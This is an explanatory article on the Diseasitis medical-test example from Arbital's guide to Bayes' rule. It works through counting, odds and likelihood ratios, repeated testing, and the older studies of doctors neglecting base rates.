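# Diseasitis: the medical-test example in Arbital's guide to Bayes' rule

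## The problem and its solution by counting

Diseasitis is an invented illness. It is the main worked example in a guide to Bayes' rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others wrote for the website Arbital in 2016. Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that gives how much a piece of evidence should raise or lower the probability of a claim. The illness's name means "inflammation of the disease", and the example does not depend on real medicine.

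A nurse is screening students for Diseasitis. The nurse knows from past studies of the population that around 20% of the students have it at this time of year. The test is a tongue depressor with a chemical strip, which turns black for 90% of students who have the illness and 30% of those who don't. One student gets a black result. What is the probability that this student is sick?

The answer in Arbital's *Frequency diagrams* is 3/7, or about 43%, so a student with a black result is more likely to be healthy than sick.

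### Where the example comes from

Yudkowsky and the programmer Alexei Andreev started Arbital in 2015, hoping to build a better Wikipedia. Each page would explain one concept, and the software would arrange pages in a sequence to suit what a reader already knew. According to Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018), Yudkowsky wrote the Bayes guide to show off the platform, and the team spent a few months revising it. The guide replaced Yudkowsky's older essay *Bayes' Theorem*, which used figures for breast cancer and mammography.

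The guide's front page, Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, offers four routes: one fast page for people who read algebra easily, or a sequence of 3, 8 or 12 pages. The three-page route covers counting, then a picture of two streams of water, then the general rule in terms of odds. Both longer routes begin with the same three pages. All four routes use Diseasitis. Soares has the byline on an archived copy of the counting page (*Frequency diagrams*, 2016). Yudkowsky has the byline on the other two, *Waterfall diagrams and relative odds* (2016) and *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016).

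Arbital's *Some men just want to watch the world learn* summarises a quick survey of early readers, in which 45% of respondents said they would definitely send the guide to a friend who wanted to learn the rule, and another 45% said they probably would. The survey measured enthusiasm, and nobody gave the respondents a new problem to solve. Andreev could not tell whether the format had helped them or whether Yudkowsky simply wrote well.

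Arbital ended in 2017. In February 2025, the team that runs LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning, moved Arbital's public pages there and described the move in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

### Counting a hundred students

The three percentages in the problem have standard names. The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition, here 20%. The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of sick people who test positive, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy people who test positive, here 30%.

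The true-positive rate describes sick patients and the false-positive rate describes healthy ones, so the two need not add up to 100%, and neither can be worked out from the other. A strip that turned black for everybody would have a perfect true-positive rate but couldn't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones.

Both rates are conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one thing on the assumption that another is true. In the usual notation the assumption stands to the right of a vertical bar, so P(black | sick) = 0.9 and P(black | healthy) = 0.3. The nurse wants P(sick | black), which has the same two words in the other order. The general definition is

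P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y).

In Yudkowsky's gloss, one looks only at the cases where Y holds and asks how many of them are also cases of X.

Soares does exactly this with heads instead of symbols. Imagine 100 students, 20 of them sick and 80 healthy. Of the 20 sick students, 90% turn the strip black, which makes 18. Of the 80 healthy students, 30% do, which makes 24. That fills in everything:

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
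|---|---|---|---|
| Black result | 18 | 24 | 42 |
| No black result | 2 | 56 | 58 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The nurse has seen a black result, so only the top row matters. It holds 42 students, of whom 18 are sick, so the probability that a student with a black result is sick is 18/42 = 3/7. The accompanying drawing is a frequency diagram, which shows the whole population split into sick and healthy and then by test result.

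Soares asks the reader to picture a bag containing all 42 students with black results, and a hand pulling one out at random. This image links the counts for the whole group to the nurse's question about one student. If the nurse knows nothing that sets this student apart from the other 41, the chance that this one is sick is the share of sick students in the bag. Yudkowsky, in *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule*, doesn't need this link because he asks what fraction of the patients with black results are sick.

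The class size of 100 is only for convenience. With 1,000 students, the figures would be 180 and 420, and the fraction would be the same. The counts are averages, so a real class of 100 might not contain exactly 18 sick students with black results. Soares calls counting the hard way to solve the problem, since there is a shortcut using odds and likelihood ratios.

Soares leaves as an exercise the chance that a student is sick if the strip does not turn black. The second row of the table has 58 such students, of whom 2 are sick, so the chance is 2/58 = 1/29, or about 3.4%. A negative result is good news, but two of every hundred students tested will be sick and still get one.

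Testing does not change the total number of sick students. The 42 students with black results each have a 3/7 chance of being sick, and the other 58 each have a 1/29 chance, which gives 18 + 2 = 20 sick students, the number the nurse started with. The test sorts the class into a group where Diseasitis is common and a group where it is rare.

Some readers answer a different question without noticing. In a comment on Soares's page, Travis Rivera said he had seen people think the question was how accurate the test is. The table shows that the strip gives the correct result for 18 sick students and 56 healthy ones, or 74 of the 100. The 74% is a share of all the students, the 90% is a share of the sick ones, and the 43% is a share of those with black results.

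### Why 90% is tempting

Soares says many medical students find the answer hard to accept at first. They don't see how a patient who tests positive can still probably be healthy when the test catches 90% of cases.

People who answer 90% are mistaking P(black | sick) for P(sick | black), an error known as the inverse fallacy. Doctors also make it with real tests. Yudkowsky's older essay describes people as replacing the base rate with the true-positive rate, as if the test result made what they knew before irrelevant. This answer doesn't account for how many healthy students could get a false positive. A healthy student is only a third as likely as a sick one to get a black result, but there are four times as many healthy students, so they make up most of the 42 students with black results.

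Knowing only that the strip turns black for 90% of sick students leaves almost any answer possible, because the answer also depends on the other numbers. If the strip also turned black for 90% of healthy students, 18 sick and 72 healthy students would test positive, and a student with a black result would still have a 20% chance of being sick. If the strip never turned black for a healthy student, a black result would prove that the student was sick. If the base rate were 25% instead of 20% and the strip were unchanged, half of the students with black results would be sick.

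A positive result raises the probability that the student is sick from 20% (the prior probability) to 43% (the posterior probability). This makes it evidence of sickness, even though 43% is too low for the nurse to conclude that the student is sick. A reader who has rejected 90% as the answer can miss this and decide that the test is useless because the student is probably healthy anyway. In the older essay, Yudkowsky says that the result "slides" the original probability, up for a positive and down for a negative. Soares has the nurse go on to further and perhaps more expensive tests, which seems right for a result that is informative but inconclusive.

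### Whose base rate?

Santiago Romero Brufau, another commenter on Soares's page, explained the surprise differently. People generally come to a clinic because they have symptoms or have been near someone who is ill, so they are sick much more often than the general population. If 20% is the rate for everyone, it is too low for a patient at the clinic, and readers who expect a higher answer may be drawing on sound experience.

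The problem, however, gives the base rate of the group the nurse is screening. In Arbital's *Diseasitis*, the page that states the problem on its own, the 20% applies to "a screening population like this one", and the question asks for the probability "given only that information". The nurse is testing students in general and has no sore throat to take into account, so the figure for students in general is the right one. Still, the story has a student who "comes into the office", so a doctor could easily picture a patient.

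The same method can be used to work through the objection. Suppose the nurse tested only students who had come in feeling ill, half of them had Diseasitis, and the strip turned black at the same rates for sick and healthy students as before. Out of 100 such students, 45 sick and 15 healthy would get black results, so the answer would be 75%. For 90% to be correct, three quarters of the students coming in would have to be sick. A doctor with patients like that would be right to say 90% about them, but the figure would not apply to a screening programme.

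### The same four numbers without a crowd

Dividing the four counts by 100 gives probabilities of 18%, 24%, 2% and 56%, which do not depend on there being a hundred students. The guide presents these probabilities in two ways.

Arbital's *Square visualization of probabilities on two events* represents the probabilities as areas in a square with sides of length 1. A vertical line divides the square into a red column for sickness, 0.2 wide, and a blue column for health, 0.8 wide. The dark part of each column represents black results and covers 0.9 of the red column's height and 0.3 of the blue column's. Each block's area is its width times its height, so the dark blocks have areas of 0.18 (red) and 0.24 (blue), and the light blocks have areas of 0.02 (red) and 0.56 (blue).

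This picture is good at exposing the mistake. Within the red column the dark block dwarfs the light one, 0.18 to 0.02, and that is the comparison that makes 90% feel right. But it compares sick patients who test positive with sick patients who test negative, and the nurse already knows that the result was positive. The useful comparison runs across the square, between the two dark blocks, and there the blue one is bigger. Written out, the calculation is

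P(sick | black) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 3/7.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Belief revision as probability elimination*, treats the four numbers as the probabilities of four possibilities for a single patient. A black result rules out the two possibilities with a negative result, which together had 58% of the probability. Since only the other two possibilities remain, their combined 42% has to be scaled up to 100%. They keep their proportions, 18 to 24, and become 43% and 57%.

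Yudkowsky's other example on that page involves a lost pair of socks. There is a 4/5 chance that they are in one of the eight drawers of a dresser, each equally likely, and a 1/5 chance that they are somewhere else in the room. So each drawer starts with 10% and the rest of the room with 20%. Someone opens six drawers and finds nothing. That removes 60%, leaving 20% for the room and 10% for each unopened drawer, and scaling these up to total 100% gives 50%, 25% and 25%. The chance that the socks are in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 25%, and the chance that they were never in the dresser has risen from 20% to 50%.

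### The assassin with a dagger

Yudkowsky then reuses the Diseasitis numbers in an example with no population. A king thinks a very odd person at court is around 20% likely to be an assassin. The 20% means that, having weighed everything up, the king would bet at odds of 1 : 4. It does not mean that a fifth of such people are assassins, since there are no other such people. The king also judges that this person would be 90% likely to own a dagger if an assassin, and about 30% likely if not. The guards search the suspect and find a dagger.

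The arithmetic is the same as for the student with the black strip, so the king should now be about 43% confident. The justification is different, however. Anyone who accepts the nurse's counts must accept that 18 of the 42 students are sick, because that is a fact about proportions. The king has only opinions, and a Bayesian needs further assumptions to treat them like the counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* identifies two main ones: rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and they change according to a rule called conditionalization.

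The usual argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is about betting, and Alan Hájek sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*. It treats a person's degree of belief in a claim as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the king's price is 0.20 for "this is an assassin" and 0.70 for "this is not an assassin". A courtier can buy both bets from the king for 0.90 and collect 1 whichever claim is true, so the king is certain to lose 0.10. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book, and a person is open to one if and only if their prices break the laws of probability.

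I assume few kings set prices so exactly, and Hájek raises this difficulty among others. Someone may refuse to bet, or may buy only at a lower price than they would sell at, because their opinion is imprecise. They may also bet in a way that hides what they think. "Around 20%" sounds like an imprecise opinion. The argument is strongest for a person who already has exact degrees of belief, and it is less clear what it requires of someone without them.

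Given the 20%, 90% and 30%, the laws of probability require the king to believe, before the search, that the suspect is 3/7 likely to be an assassin *if* there is a dagger. Conditionalization adds that on finding the dagger, and learning nothing else, the king should adopt 3/7 as the new degree of belief. The condition about learning nothing else matters. Dewi Morgan, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, imagined the king going on to look for poisons and listening devices, and counting each find as separate evidence. The king would then be almost certain that a doctor carrying knives, drugs and a stethoscope was an assassin. After finding the knives, the king should ask how often innocent people *who carry knives* also carry drugs, not how often innocent people in general do.

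The 20% doesn't follow from either assumption. A more trusting king who began at 2%, and agreed about the daggers, would end at just under 6%, and no one could make a Dutch book against either king. The nurse could settle such a disagreement by looking at the population studies. Yudkowsky's older essay holds that priors are true or false like any other answer, and can be checked against reality. That is plainly so for the share of students with Diseasitis, but it is harder to say what the king would check. Even a confession would only show that the suspect was an assassin, which both kings had considered possible.

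## The same problem in odds and likelihood ratios

The dagger triples the odds for both kings, so they agree on how strong the evidence is. Percentages obscure this, because one king moves from 20% to 43% and the other from 2% to just under 6%.

### From 1 : 4 to 3 : 4

The odds of a claim are the ratio of the chance that it is true to the chance that it is false. A student has a 20% chance of being sick and an 80% chance of being healthy, so the odds of sickness are 20 : 80, or 1 : 4, meaning one sick student for every four healthy ones. *Odds* (Soares, 2016) uses the example of a bag with twice as many blue marbles as red. The odds of drawing blue are 2 : 1, which is the same as 4 : 2 or 600 : 300 because only the relative sizes matter.

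The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A sick student has a 90% chance of a black result and a healthy one has a 30% chance, so the likelihood ratio of a black result is 0.90/0.30 = 3, or 3 : 1. The guide also calls likelihood ratios "relative likelihoods". The medical article *Likelihood ratios* describes the two rates as "immune to the prevalence", meaning they do not depend on the base rate.

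To solve the problem, multiply the two ratios term by term:

(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) = (1 × 3 : 4 × 1) = (3 : 4)

In the count, 18 sick students and 24 healthy students had black results. Dividing both numbers by six gives three sick students for every four healthy ones.

The last step is to convert odds of 3 : 4 into the probability the nurse wanted, and several readers of the guide got lost there. One of them, Steffi Gränert, followed everything except where the first 3 in 3/(3 + 4) came from, and worked that out by the end of the comment. Odds compare the sick students with the healthy ones, whereas a probability compares the sick students with all the students. If a room holds three sick students and four healthy ones, three of the seven are sick, so the chance of picking a sick one is 3/(3 + 4) = 3/7. Reading 3 : 4 as the fraction 3/4 gives a 75% chance of sickness, when the correct figure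 is about 43%.

Soares calls this division by the total "normalization", and it works only if the terms cover every possibility. Suppose a bag holds one red marble, two blue ones and a hundred green ones. The odds of red against blue are 1 : 2, but the chance of drawing red is 1/103, not 1/3. Normalization works for the nurse's odds because every student is either sick or healthy.

### The waterfall

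Yudkowsky uses a picture of a waterfall to show why the two ratios are enough. A red stream carrying 20 gallons a second at the top stands for the sick students, and a blue stream carrying 80 stands for the healthy ones. Some of the water runs off to the side on the way down, but 90% of the red water and 30% of the blue water fall into the same pool. So 18 gallons of red and 24 gallons of blue arrive every second, and 3/7 of the water in the pool is red.

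If both streams double, to 40 and 160 gallons, the pool receives 36 gallons of red water and 48 of blue. It fills twice as fast, but the mixture is the same purple. If the streams instead keep their original size and the shares that get through are halved, to 45% and 15%, the pool receives 9 gallons of red and 12 of blue, and the color is still the same. The color depends only on the ratio between the streams, 1 : 4, and the ratio between the shares, 3 : 1.

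Katriel Friedman, a reader, was not convinced that the picture helped, because it still gives the shares as 90% and 30% when the hard part is seeing that only their ratio matters. Another reader, Robert Eidschun, supplied algebra that answers this objection. If *f* is the share of blue water that reaches the pool, the share of red water is three times as large, or 3*f*. The pool then receives 3*f* × 20 = 60*f* gallons of red and *f* × 80 = 80*f* gallons of blue, and 60*f* : 80*f* is 3 : 4 whatever *f* is. In Diseasitis *f* is 0.30, but it could be anything up to one third, when all of the red water would reach the pool.

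### The rule and its proof

The general rule is that the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal the posterior odds. This is the odds form of Bayes' rule, and for Diseasitis it reads:

P(sick)/P(healthy) × P(black | sick)/P(black | healthy) = P(sick | black)/P(healthy | black)

Yudkowsky's proof needs only the definition of conditional probability, and takes three steps.

1. Multiply the fractions on the left. By the definition, P(sick) × P(black | sick) is P(sick and black), the share of all students who are sick and get a black result. The same goes for the healthy students underneath. In numbers, 0.20/0.80 × 0.90/0.30 = 0.18/0.24.
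2. Divide the top and the bottom by P(black), which is 0.42. This leaves the value of the fraction unchanged, and gives (0.18/0.42)/(0.24/0.42).
3. Apply the definition again. P(sick and black)/P(black) is P(sick | black), so the fraction is now the posterior odds, 0.43/0.57.

In the second step, 0.42 appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. You can therefore use the shortcut without knowing how many students get a black result.

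Nor does the proof require "sick" and "healthy" to be the only possibilities. The rule holds for any two claims, and so for any number of them taken together. Arbital illustrates this with a murder in which Reverend Green is 80% likely to be the killer, Mrs. White 8% and Colonel Mustard 4%, with the other 8% left for everyone else. The victim turns out to have died by a wrench, which these three would use 60%, 90% and 30% of the time. So

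(20 : 2 : 1) × (2 : 3 : 1) = (40 : 6 : 1)

and Green is now 40 times as likely as Mustard to be the killer. A detective can work this out without any idea of how the remaining suspects feel about wrenches. To say how likely Green is to be guilty, though, the detective would have to consider them too.

### Each result has its own ratio

The likelihood ratio of 3 : 1 applies only to a black result. If the strip does not turn black, the ratio is 10 : 70, or 1 : 7, because 10% of sick students and 70% of healthy ones get that result. Then (1 : 4) × (1 : 7) = (1 : 28), which is a 1/29 probability of sickness, the same as by counting. A negative result is therefore stronger evidence of health than a black result is of sickness, since it divides the odds of sickness by seven, while a black result multiplies them by three.

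Two tests can have the same likelihood ratio for a positive result but different ratios for a negative one. Yudkowsky compares the strip with a test that is positive for 60% of sick people and 20% of healthy ones. This test also has a likelihood ratio of 3 : 1 for a positive result, so a student who tested positive would again have a 43% chance of being sick. But its ratio for a negative result is 40 : 80, or 1 : 2. A student who tested negative would have 1 : 8 odds of being sick, or an 11% chance, compared with 3.4% for the strip. It would miss eight of the 20 sick students, while the strip misses two.

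Two tests can also have the same likelihood ratio for a negative result but different ratios for a positive one. A test that is negative for 9% of sick people and 63% of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 1 : 7 for a negative result, the same as the strip. Its ratio for a positive result is 91 : 37, or about 2.5 : 1, which is a little lower than the strip's 3 : 1.

The diagnostic odds ratio combines the likelihood ratios of both results into a single figure. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025), a statistical paper about animal experiments, defines it as the likelihood ratio of a positive result divided by that of a negative result. It comes to 3 ÷ 1/7 = 21 for the strip and 3 ÷ 1/2 = 6 for the 60% and 20% test. It is useful for choosing between tests, but it doesn't help a nurse who already has a result and needs to know how strong that evidence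 is.

### The same evidence at other base rates

Yudkowsky gives readers a second problem to do in their heads. In a batch of widgets, 10% are bad, and 12% of the bad widgets and 4% of the good ones emit sparks. What percentage of sparking widgets are bad? The prior odds are 1 : 9 and the likelihood ratio is 12 : 4, which is 3 : 1 again. Multiplying gives 3 : 9, or 1 : 3, so 1/(1 + 3) = 25% of sparking widgets are bad.

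The sparks and the black strip are equally strong evidence, but the sparks raise the probability by 15 percentage points, compared with 23 for the strip. The table shows how evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 : 1 changes the probability from other starting points, including some from the stories about the king and the clinic.

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
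|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 : 49 | 3 : 49 | 6% |
| 10% | 1 : 9 | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| 20% | 1 : 4 | 3 : 4 | 43% |
| 50% | 1 : 1 | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| 75% | 3 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 90% |

The table keeps the likelihood ratio the same as the base rate changes, but in real patients the ratio may change too. According to *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer's disease*, a test's likelihood ratio varies with the setting, earlier tests, and patients' age and sex. For example, if the strip reacted more reliably in students with bad sore throats, the calculation for a clinic full of such students would need a new likelihood ratio as well as a new base rate.

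### A second black result

Suppose the nurse tests the same student again, and the strip turns black again. It is tempting to multiply by 3 : 1 a second time:

(1 : 4) × (3 : 1) × (3 : 1) = (9 : 4)

which is a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. This is correct if the two errors are independent given the student's health. In other words, a healthy student who has had one false positive must be no more likely than any other healthy student to have another, and a sick student whom the strip has missed once must be no more likely to be missed again.

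Yudkowsky imagines a bathtub of coins in which half are fair, a third land heads 25% of the time and a sixth land heads 75% of the time. Someone draws a coin and throws heads, tails, heads. The prior odds are 3 : 2 : 1, and the likelihood ratios are 2 : 1 : 3 for each head and 2 : 3 : 1 for the tail. One throw of a coin doesn't affect the next, so these can all be multiplied together. The result is 24 : 6 : 9, which gives a probability of 24/39, or about 62%, that the coin is fair. Soares (2016) also points out in *Odds form to probability form* that one has to convert to a probability only once, at the end.

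Repeated tests on the same student may not be independent, as coin flips are. Suppose the strip reacts to something in the student's mouth that will still be there for the second test. Then all 18 sick students and all 24 healthy ones with a first black result will get another. The second result has a likelihood ratio of 1 : 1, so the student still has a 43% chance of being sick. If only the false positives were certain to recur, and sick students still had a 90% chance of a black result each time, 16.2 sick students and 24 healthy ones would get a second black result. That result would lower the chance of sickness to 40%.

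Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives a formula for the number of consecutive positive results needed to reach a chosen probability of disease. For Diseasitis, reaching 95% takes four. Balayla warns that the formula requires independent results, which repeating the same test under the same conditions may not provide. The paper therefore recommends following a positive result with a different test if one is available.

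Galipeau, Xavier and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous false positive results by SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen testing*, describe a case that shows why. A Canadian woman kept testing positive for Covid-19 on one brand of home test, and kept isolating herself. The researchers found no virus in her saliva and no sign in her blood of a recent infection, and two other brands gave negative results. They could not identify the cause. Whatever it was, four more positives on the same brand would not have been further evidence that she was infected.

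Most real tests probably fall somewhere between the coins and this woman. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call independence a "strong assumption" and give figures for patients who twice took a stool test that can point to bowel cancer. The first test was positive for 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without, a likelihood ratio of about 9 : 1. Multiplying the odds by 9 : 1 twice would give a patient with two positives a 39% chance of cancer. But 8 patients with cancer and 63 without were positive both times, so the chance was 8/71, or 11%. Ten cancers are too few for a precise figure, but nearly half of the 129 patients with a false positive got a second one, which makes the second positive much weaker evidence than the first.

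A second test can still be worth doing. Connor, Rogova and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Single vs Repeated Rapid SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Testing*, studied a company that screened staff without symptoms for Covid-19 and offered anyone who tested positive another rapid test within the hour. A more accurate laboratory test confirmed only 38% of the first positives, but 92% of the cases where both rapid tests were positive. Their counts imply that 345 uninfected people took the second test and 17 of them tested positive again. If the errors had been independent, only about one would have, because 0.2% of all the first tests were false positives. People who had one false positive were therefore more likely to have another, but this was rare enough that a second positive was still strong evidence of infection.

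The nurse should therefore ask how often a second black result occurs among sick students *who have already had one*, and how often it occurs among healthy students who have already had one. The king had to ask the same kind of question about people who carry knives. The nurse should then multiply the odds by the ratio of the two rates.

Arbital's guide includes a true story of someone getting this wrong at a workshop on reasoning, where people were betting on whether two participants were a couple. The pair had gone to a museum together and, on another day, to one of their workplaces. One bettor judged each outing to be 12 times as likely for a couple as for strangers, multiplied the odds by 12 twice, and became almost certain that they were a couple. They were childhood acquaintances. According to the guide, the bettor had counted the same surprise twice, since two people with some reason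 to visit a museum together may well visit a workplace too. A reader replied that the real mistake was to leave out friendship. These seem to me to be the same mistake, because the museum trip should have made friendship more likely, and the second trip is hardly surprising between friends.

### Three quarters of a sick student

Odds of 1 : 4 can be written as the fraction 1/4, so the calculation reduces to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Arbital calls this the proportional form of Bayes' rule. A student is a quarter as likely to be sick as healthy before the test, and three quarters as likely after a black result. Among students with black results, there are 0.75 sick students for every healthy one, so the probability of being sick is 0.75/(0.75 + 1) = 3/7, as before.

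The accompanying picture replaces the waterfall's streams with two spotlights shining through lenses. The blue beam represents health and keeps its brightness of 1 as it passes through its lens. The red beam represents sickness, and its lens triples its brightness from 0.25 to 0.75. This is the same calculation as in the waterfall, but with the blue side fixed at 1, so only the red side needs any arithmetic.

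This version is easy to say aloud. In the guide's example, a doctor tells a patient that people like them are a thousand times as likely to be healthy as sick, that the test is only a hundred times as likely to be positive for the sick as for the healthy, and that the patient is therefore still ten times as likely to be healthy. Making the same point by counting whole people would take a crowd of many thousands. Odds also separate what the nurse knows about the population from what the nurse knows about the test strip, so the nurse can revise one without redoing the other.

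However, people find odds difficult. In *Odds or Probability?*, the statistician Wasserstein advises writers to use probability when in doubt, because readers usually find odds harder. In *Confusion Between Odds and Probability, a Pandemic?*, Fulton, Mendez and colleagues (2012) found the two mixed up in five public sources, including material on the Texas Lottery.

Odds also leave out how many people are involved. If a strip turned black for only 9% of sick students and 3% of healthy ones, a black result would still have a likelihood ratio of 3 : 1, and a student who got one would still have a 43% chance of being sick. But the strip would miss about 18 of the 20 sick students in the class. This is obvious in a drawing of the hundred students but can't be worked out from the 3 : 1 ratio.

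## The older medical problems on base-rate neglect

Decades before the guide, researchers gave doctors problems like Diseasitis, but with rarer diseases and more accurate tests. Their results are the usual evidence that doctors suffer from base-rate neglect, which means giving the base rate too little weight when interpreting evidence.

### One person in a thousand

In 1978, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys published a short study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They described a disease that one person in 1,000 has and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. They asked medically trained people how likely someone with a positive result was to have the disease, assuming they knew nothing about the person's symptoms or signs. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% gave the right answer of 2%, and 45% answered 95%.

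Among 1,000 people, one is sick and about 50 of the 999 healthy ones test positive, so a person with a positive result has about a 1 in 51 chance of being sick. This assumes that the test detects every sick person, because the question doesn't give the true-positive rate. The omission makes little difference, since the chance would be about 1% if the test detected only half of the sick, and it would stay below 2% at any true-positive rate.

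The phrase "false positive rate" is a bigger problem because a reader could take it to mean the share of positive results that are false. On that reading, 95% is correct and needs no calculation. People with medical training ought to know the term, but some of the 45% may have read it this way.

Manrai and colleagues repeated the question at one hospital in 2014. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that six of the 25 attending (senior) physicians got it right. Interns and residents did no better, and the most common answer was again 95%.

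A later survey filled both gaps in the wording. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, questioned 553 American primary care practitioners, nine tenths of them doctors. In their version of the question, the test had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative, so the false-positive rate was still 5%. The median answer was 95%, and at least three quarters answered 95% or more. Ambiguous wording therefore can't be the main reason people get this problem wrong.

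### From a breast lump to routine screening

The other classic problem concerns mammography, the X-ray test for breast cancer. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, looked at how physicians use a mammogram when deciding whether to biopsy a breast mass that might be malignant. Galloway (2011), in *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry*, gives the figures. Before the mammogram, a woman has a 1% risk of cancer. The test is positive for 79.2% of women with cancer and negative for 90.4% of women without it. If her mammogram is positive, the chance that she has cancer is 7.7%, but about 95% of the physicians put it at roughly 75%.

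Eddy described these physicians as "an informal group of approximately 100", so the 95% is a rough report, not a survey result. *Explaining computation of predictive values*, a later report on a trial of teaching methods, states the figure more firmly, saying that 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive *screening* mammogram at between 70% and 80%.

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, a paper on tree diagrams, gives the now-standard wording, which it describes as adapted from Eddy. The patient is now attending a routine screening and has no lump. The base rate is still 1%, although women with a lump and women at a routine screening are different populations. With a sensitivity of a round 80% and the same false-positive rate of 9.6%, the answer is 7.8%. Morgan and colleagues put the base rate at only 0.2% to 0.3% for a 45-year-old with no symptoms or risk factors.

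Yudkowsky's older essay, *Bayes' Theorem*, opens with the screening version. Of 10,000 women aged forty, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 women without cancer, 950 also test positive, so the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 80/1,030, or about 7.8%. Yudkowsky says that usually only around 15% of doctors get this right, citing the 1978 study, Eddy, and a 1995 paper by the psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage.

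The essay then changes the test but keeps the same group of women. An imaginary "mammography+" still detects 80% of cancers but gives a false positive to one healthy woman in a million, so a woman who tests positive has a 99.988% chance of having cancer.

Yudkowsky also considers how the results affect the women. Positive results from the ordinary mammogram frighten 950 women without cancer and 80 with it. Mammography+ frightens almost no one without cancer, and the 80 women with it learn sooner what they would have learned from further tests anyway.

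The next problem is easier and closer to Diseasitis. In the abridged version, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem*, a barrel holds plastic eggs, 40% of which contain pearls. Blue paint is on 30% of the eggs with pearls and 10% of the empty ones. The likelihood ratio for blue paint is 3 : 1, the same as for the black strip, and a blue egg has a 2/3 chance of containing a pearl. Yudkowsky suggests trying the problem without pencil and paper. Diseasitis combines the medical setting of the first problem with arithmetic about as easy as that of the egg problem.

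The original essay now opens with a note that calls it obsolete and urges readers to read the Arbital guide instead.

The guide also cites Eddy's chapter as its example of studies showing that people reason better with counts than with percentages. This is probably the wrong citation. The chapter's abstract is about physicians' errors with mammogram results and mentions no comparison of formats, and the question that Galloway describes uses only percentages. Galloway credits the finding about counts to Gigerenzer and co-workers, as does Yudkowsky's abridged essay, and their experiments came more than a decade after Eddy's chapter. The chapter is still a good source for the claim that doctors make mistakes with these problems.

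### The four problems side by side

The Arbital guide also has a rare-disease problem. A cancer affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right for 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who don't. Someone who tests positive, with no other reason to suspect the cancer, has a 1 in 102 chance of having it. The table compares this problem with the others, and its last column shows what each answer would be if the disease were as common as Diseasitis.

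| Problem | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Posterior probability | If the base rate were 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseasitis | 1 : 4 | 3 : 1 | 3 : 4 | 43% | 43% |
| Mammography | 1 : 99 | 8.3 : 1 | 1 : 11.9 | 7.8% | 68% |
| The 1978 problem, if the test misses no one | 1 : 999 | 20 : 1 | 1 : 50 | 2% | 83% |
| The guide's cancer | 1 : 9,999 | 99 : 1 | 1 : 101 | 1% | 96% |

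A positive result on the strip, the weakest of the four tests, gives the highest probability that the patient is sick, while a positive result on the cancer test, the strongest, gives the lowest. This happens because the diseases have different base rates. If every disease had a base rate of 20%, the order would reverse.

Changing the base rate of Diseasitis while keeping the same strip has just as large an effect. A black result would mean a 75% chance of being sick if half the students had Diseasitis, but about 3% if one in a hundred had it.

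The milder numbers in Diseasitis make the problem easier to solve and to draw. A class of 100 divides into whole students, whereas a group of 100 women at a mammography screening would include one with cancer and an expected 0.8 true positives. Yudkowsky used 10,000 women and still had to round 950.4 false positives down to 950. One reader worked through the guide's cancer problem by counting a million people, got 1 in 102, got the same answer using odds, and still asked where they had gone wrong.

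Diseasitis also makes it easy to notice when someone misreads odds of 3 : 4 as a probability of 3/4, because the correct probability is 3/7. The same mistake is harder to notice with a rare disease. In the guide's cancer example, misreading odds of 1 : 101 gives a probability of 1/101, which is nearly equal to the correct 1/102.

The guide's example lacks the shock of the older problems. Someone who answers 95% to the 1978 problem would tell a patient that they almost certainly have a disease that 50 out of 51 such patients don't have. That answer is nearly fifty times too high, while a nurse who answers 90% for Diseasitis is off by a factor of about two and would probably order further tests either way. A reader who had seen only Diseasitis could conclude that a base rate makes a positive result somewhat less convincing, without suspecting that a patient who tests positive on a test that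 is right 99% of the time can still be 99% likely to be healthy.

### Two errors with different answers

*Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, a report on a trial with medical students, lists two mistakes that students and professionals make. They confuse the chance of disease after a positive test with the test's sensitivity, and they overlook how common the disease is. These mistakes usually give different answers, though people often call both base-rate neglect.

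The first is the inverse fallacy, which gives 90% for Diseasitis. Someone who commits it ignores the false-positive rate as well as the base rate.

Someone who ignores only the base rate still uses both of the test's rates. They see that a black result is three times as likely for a sick student as for a healthy one, and conclude that the odds of sickness are 3 : 1, or 75%. This amounts to assuming that half the students are sick. Someone who gives the base rate some weight, but too little, will answer somewhere between 43% and 75%.

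| Problem | Correct answer | Inverse fallacy | Ignoring the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseasitis | 43% | 90% | 75% |
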